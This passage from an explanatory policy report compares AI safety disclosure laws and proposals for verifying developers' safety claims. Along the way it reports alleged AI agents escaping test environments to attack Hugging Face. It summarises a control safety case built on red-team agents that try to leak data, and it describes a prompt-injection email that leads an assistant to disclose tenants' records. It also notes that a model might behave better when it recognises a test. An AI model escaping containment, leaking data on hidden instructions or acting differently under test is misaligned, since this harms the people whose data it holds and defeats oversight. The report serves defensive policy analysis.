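The EU's AI Act covers more companies and requires more evidence. Any provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model information about its abilities and limits, and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more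 than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the AI Office a safety report on each of their most powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
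|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Where the documents go | Mostly to the public | Mostly to the public | Mostly to the AI Office and business customers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
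| Who enforces it | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |

The European Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, even if the company was only negligent. For a developer with €30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €900 million. The Commission can also test a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. No other law discussed here gives the enforcer comparable powers to check a safety claim. But buyers and journalists cannot read most of what the AI Office receives.

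There appear to be no public fines under California's SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission has had the power to impose fines under the AI Act's rules for only four months. The best-known complaint under SB 53 is the Midas Project's accusation in September that OpenAI had released models without promised risk assessments.

### Could a false model card break the False Claims Act?

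In principle, if a vendor knowingly gives an agency a false card to win a contract, each later invoice may be a false claim. M-26-04 makes such a case easier to bring because the vendor now submits the card in response to an official request, whereas previously an agency might have read it on the developer's website. A reseller that passed on the card in good faith would lack the knowledge required for liability, but the developer could be liable for causing the false claim, much as a parts supplier can be.

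The outcome would depend heavily on the statement. Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to answer the public's questions about benefits, and the card contains the three invented statements below.

| Statement in the card | Could the government prove it false? | Would it affect the decision to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model answered 96 per cent of 2,000 questions about benefits correctly," when the real figure was 81 | Yes, from the developer's own test records | Very probably, since the agency is buying these answers |
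| "We make reasonable efforts to keep the model objective" | Only with evidence that staff knew they were making no real effort | Perhaps, if the agency has enforced the requirement before |
| "The model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons" | Only if the developer did not believe it or hid contrary results | Doubtful, because the agency wants help with benefits |

The last row shows a limit of the Act as a safeguard for AI. The Act protects the government's money, so a lie about a danger to the public may be immaterial to a particular purchase. An agency that bought the same model for biological research would have a much better case.

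OMB tried to deal with materiality in advance by telling agencies to identify the documentation requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". Under *Escobar* that label does not settle the question, and if agencies accept empty cards or keep paying after they learn that a card is wrong, a supplier will cite that in its defence. The label is also tied to the neutrality and truthfulness principles, and its stated purpose is to help agencies terminate contracts, so a court might not extend it to a false statement about weapons.

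Vague wording would protect suppliers here as it did with the Common Form. The GSA clause calls for "reasonable efforts" and for notice of a "material change that materially increases" bias, and honest engineers could disagree about both. The government would again need emails or a witness to prove what the company believed.

No public False Claims Act case appears to rest on a model card.

### Cases over AI companies' own safety statements

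Regulators have already acted on such statements under consumer protection law. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software invents seriously wrong statements) of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that in future it would explain how it defines and calculates such figures.

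In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission made a similar complaint against IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. The company had claimed that its software had no racial or gender bias and was trained on millions of faces. The commission alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people and that the company lacked evidence for its claim about bias. IntelliVision settled without a fine and may not repeat such claims without proper testing.

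Both companies had published claims specific enough to test, one of a number and the other of zero bias. Neither case required an official form or signature.

In the largest case, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face by the company's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

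The suit rests partly on OpenAI's own statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments they could not escape. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

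Bonta brought the case under two older California laws, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. The public nuisance law concerns what OpenAI did and would apply even if the company had never published anything about safety. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public, and the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people. It does not have to prove the two hardest parts of a False Claims Act case, which are that the company knew the statement was false and that someone paid for something because of it.

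Under the older law, the state would also avoid the difficulty of showing that the attack on Hugging Face involved a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The penalties may be larger too. The maximum is $2,500 per violation, but a court can count violations by the number of people a statement reached. If the court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers, the maximum would be $250 million. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another law can count as unfair competition.

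The disputed statements are mostly about OpenAI's conduct, such as whether it monitored its models during tests. A court can compare them with logs, internal policies and employees' testimony. Some of the wording may still be too general to prove false. OpenAI will probably argue that "robust" monitoring is general praise, like the SolarWinds press releases. The state has a stronger claim if OpenAI described specific controls that were not working.

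Getting the records may be difficult. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

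## How could an AI safety attestation avoid the same failures?

An AI safety attestation could avoid many of the software scheme's failures if it covered a named version of a model, gave a result that someone else could check, and expired. The proposals disagree mainly about whether courts, auditors, government testers, computers, or the agency that buys the model should do the checking.

Two American proposals dominate the debate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and introduced it on 23 July. It went to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will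 lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that Democrats, who then take control of both chambers, could push an AI bill through.

### Signed claims backed by liability

The cheapest design keeps the signature and penalizes false ones. Nicholas Leiserson used this argument to defend the Common Form. Two Senate bills from 2025 apply the idea to AI in different ways. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer, much as they can sue the maker of a faulty product, including when the system doesn't perform as expressly promised. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from many lawsuits over professionals' use of their models, if the developers published model cards and kept them current.

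Liability doesn't require inspectors, and it works best where insiders know whether a claim is true. But it usually comes after the harm, and a company that expects lawsuits will ask its lawyers to make its attestations vaguer, as software suppliers did. A catastrophe could also cost more than the company is worth.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to cover statements that are literally true but misleading. A developer that publishes a safety report with a new model may not knowingly include an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression". That could cover publishing only the best score from 20 runs of a test. Each day of a violation carries a separate penalty of up to $1 million, so leaving a false report online for 30 days could cost $30 million.

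However, the word "knowingly" makes this rule narrower than California's, which does not excuse an unreasonable belief. The FRONTIER Act would override parts of California's law, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names as a target. An executive who never checked a claim might then face less legal risk than today.

### Safety cases

A safety case, long used for nuclear plants and military aircraft, is a structured argument in which the developer breaks a conclusion into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The UK's AI Security Institute has promoted the method for AI. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an imaginary AI agent working inside a company. The conclusion is that the agent will not leak sensitive data. As evidence, testers build versions of the agent that try to leak data and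 see whether the company's safeguards stop them. The argument needs three more claims: that the testers tried hard enough, that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the tests, and that the company was cautious when it estimated real risk from the test results.

This makes the developer write down the reasoning from a score to a conclusion, which model cards tend to omit. An outsider could then have disputed a particular step in the Mythos 5.2 decision, such as how much weight low feasibility scores deserved.

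The danger in a safety case is that its author already knows which conclusion the argument must reach. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. He also criticised the independent adviser for supporting the work without examining it properly.

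### Licensed verifiers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes outside audits in which auditors get deep access to a company's private information. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

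Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a verifier licensed by a new Commerce Department official. Several provisions would close gaps that the defence cases exposed:

- The verifier sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a company could not sit on a bad result as MORSECORP did.
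- If the verifier learns that an earlier finding no longer holds, it has seven days to report this.
- The lead assessor signs to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material.
- The government can order another assessment to reproduce the findings, which resembles the repeat measurements in the Gujarat trial.

A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the licensed-verifier approach, welcomed the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports it too. OpenAI may also prefer one federal rule to several state ones.

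The main weakness is that the developer still chooses its verifier, and the bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce official. The standard is hard to audit because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where victims can show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Verifiers might not take the job without this protection, since few firms could insure themselves against such a loss. But with it, a careless verifier mostly risks losing its licence.

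### The dispute over licensing evaluators

Anthropic's draft would also require outside evaluators, but it would let them certify themselves. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and tell it of any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

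Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* and adds that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. But Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' own security and on models that escape containment.

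The draft is also weaker than Anthropic's earlier position. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June called for external evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it proposed that they have no financial ties to the developer and that a rating and assignment system prevent "evaluator shopping". The framework is the closest of the American proposals here to the Gujarat reform.

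Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He promised new wording clarifying that states would keep an important role in standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, partly because an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only way to see inside the company.

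There is a reasonable case against licensing, though Cimino did not make it. Officials could favour friendly verifiers or refuse critical ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers need no verifier until a year after the government first licenses one with capacity to take the work, so an administration that disliked the law could postpone this duty indefinitely by issuing no licences. Self-certification avoids that problem, but defence contractors' scores show that claims tend to be unreliable when nobody checks them. Licensing would set a minimum standard, but verifiers could still compete on leniency above it.

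### Government testing

A government laboratory does not need the developer's repeat business, and it can use classified weapons knowledge that private auditors lack. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing their most advanced models unless they comply with it. Like the FDA's power over medical devices, this would give the government leverage before a product is sold.

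The political objection is that a president can deprive a testing programme of resources, or use it against a company out of favour. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects its experience of a "capricious executive branch". The draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluator. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". Mowshowitz replied that when a danger cannot be undone, the government has to act first and argue later.

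The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act first, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could also demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

### Signed technical records

Sealed hardware, as in Schnabl and colleagues' system, and zero-knowledge proofs both spare the buyer from trusting the developer's account of a test score.

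The FRONTIER Act would only partly address these failures. Developers would have to publish the summaries in their safety reports in a machine-readable form, which would make them easier to compare but not harder to falsify. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticises the bill for not requiring records made as the work happens. That is a fair criticism, because although the verifier could see any existing records, a developer that never logged its failed test runs would have no record of them to hand over.

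The lasting objection is that a genuine record can make a poor test more convincing.

### Leaving each agency to judge

Russell Vought's memorandum M-26-05 let each agency decide what to ask software suppliers. This discretion suits AI better than software in one respect, because the risk of an AI model depends heavily on how it is used. An agency that drafts press releases with a chatbot needs different evidence from one that uses the same chatbot to assess disability claims, and only the agency knows how it uses the chatbot.

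But an agency has to be able to ask and understand the answer. Hamer and colleagues report that officials believed going beyond what the rules required could expose the government to legal challenge, and one official did not know where to turn for help when vendors pushed back. Agencies with less interest in software security are probably in a worse position.

Buyers outside government lose out too. Leiserson told Cybersecurity Dive that when the government demands better security, every user of the same commercial software benefits, and many experts blame the government's deference to Microsoft for weaknesses that led to major attacks. Ari Schwartz suggested a compromise in which agencies agree on broadly similar expectations and write them into contracts, but M-26-05 doesn't require them to.

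### A weak attestation and a stronger one

Suppose a housing agency buys an assistant called Clerk, which reads tenants' emails and answers them. An attacker could hide an instruction in an email telling Clerk to send back another tenant's records. The agency asks the supplier to attest that Clerk resists this, and the supplier offers one sentence:

> To the best of my knowledge, we test Clerk thoroughly and take reasonable steps to prevent it from disclosing personal information.

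An executive could sign this honestly whether Clerk leaked records once in a million hostile emails or once in ten. The agency could instead require the version below. The figures are invented, and the last column lists the software failure each part is meant to prevent.

| Part | What the supplier signs | Failure in the software record |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "This covers Clerk 4.2, with the attached hash, instructions and email filter." | Georgia Tech allegedly submitted a score for a model environment that nobody used. |
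| Test set | "An assessor chosen by the agency wrote 1,200 hostile emails after we had fixed this version." | Contractors chose which computers to assess. |
| Setup | "Clerk could read the mailbox and send email, as it can at the agency. The assessor sent each email once." | SBOM tools gave different lists for the same project, and buyers often did not know which tool a supplier had used. |
| Result | "Clerk disclosed a record in 6 of 1,200 trials. There were no other runs." | The Common Form covered practices, so a supplier could sign it and sell a flawed product. |
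| Uncertainty | "The rate for similar emails is probably between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent." | Loose wording hid the difference between suppliers that traced nearly all their components and those that traced almost none. |
| Exclusions | "We did not test images, languages other than English, or attackers who try again." | Some SBOMs omitted components without any warning. |
| Expiry | "This lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the version, instructions or filter change." | A signature on the Common Form carried over to later versions. |
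| Duty to update | "We will report any contrary evidence within seven days." | MORSECORP left a score on file after learning that it was wrong. |
| Access | "The agency may repeat the test without notice and inspect our logs." | Trump cancelled the plan to check a sample of forms before it began. |
| Remedy | "If 7 of 400 new emails succeed, we will cut Clerk's access to records within a day and pay for a larger test. If that confirms the problem, the agency may leave without penalty." | Lawsuits took years, and officials thought going to court over a missing SBOM would waste public money. |
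| Signature | "Our chief technology officer signs for our conduct, and the assessor signs for the result." | CISA's estimate allowed no time for the executive who signed the form. |

The stronger version gives the agency a number to act on. If it receives 10,000 hostile emails of this kind a year, it should expect about 50 leaks, and perhaps as many as 110. It might then require an employee to approve every reply before Clerk sends it, which the weak version would not have prompted it to do.

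The remedy has to allow for chance. If Clerk's true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, a test of 400 emails will usually produce about two leaks, and the probability of seven or more is below 1 in 200. If the true rate is 3 per cent, that probability is about 95 per cent. A trigger of seven leaks therefore separates a good product from a bad one fairly well. But the supplier's range includes a rate of 1.1 per cent, at which Clerk would fail about one test in six, so seven or more leaks lead to a larger test before the agency can leave.

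This format works because testers can safely try the harmful act itself. For a claim about biological weapons, the result would be mostly experts' opinions, and the supplier would need something like a safety case to explain them. This format also cannot rule out that Clerk recognises test emails and behaves better with them.

A supplier may refuse to sign it, and a small housing agency could not make the supplier sign. GSA could, by adding the same terms to the contract clause it already uses.

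### Cost, secrecy and capacity

**Small suppliers.** Requiring a full assessment for every sale would shut out small companies, a complaint machine shops made about CMMC. Much of the cost is avoidable because one test of Clerk 4.2 could serve every agency that uses it the same way. A company that builds on a large developer's model could rely on the developer's attestation for the model and test only what it added, such as access to a mailbox.

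The FRONTIER Act would protect small companies with thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which the government could raise but not lower. According to The Decoder, Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time, and its framework proposes moving to thresholds based on capability. If Anthropic is right, the bill's computing threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

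**Trade secrets.** Clerk's supplier would have to publish only a hash, not its weights or training data. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacts part of a published report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and the government can see the full version. The required description resembles the "known unknowns" that Friedman and Leiserson proposed for AIBOMs. But the exception is broad, because a developer may redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are often what a buyer most wants to understand. Officials can challenge excessive redactions in a verifier's report, but the public cannot.

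**Too few assessors.** CMMC had far too few assessors for the contractors it covered. Under the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending thresholds, probably fewer than a dozen companies would need a licensed verifier. Verifiers could hire specialist subcontractors but would remain responsible for the result, and GAO would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers. The shortage would be of skilled people, since many of those who can test leading models work for the companies that make them. Strict independence rules would therefore shrink the supply of assessors just as demand appeared.

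**Private test questions.** The assessor can keep the 1,200 emails secret, publish a hash to prove later that nobody changed them, and release them once they are no longer in use. Questions about weapons may have to stay secret permanently. The buyer then has to trust the assessor's judgement that the questions were hard enough, or ask a government laboratory to review them.

**Standards that age.** Trump cut the Common Form off from NIST's updates in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year and to revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. Nat Purser of AVERI criticised Anthropic's draft for overriding state laws without creating a federal system "that can evolve in time".

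Yearly reviews are still slow for models that change every few months. A contract can require reassessment sooner. Clerk's attestation lapses as soon as the supplier changes the model, and the assessor can write harder test emails for the next attestation.
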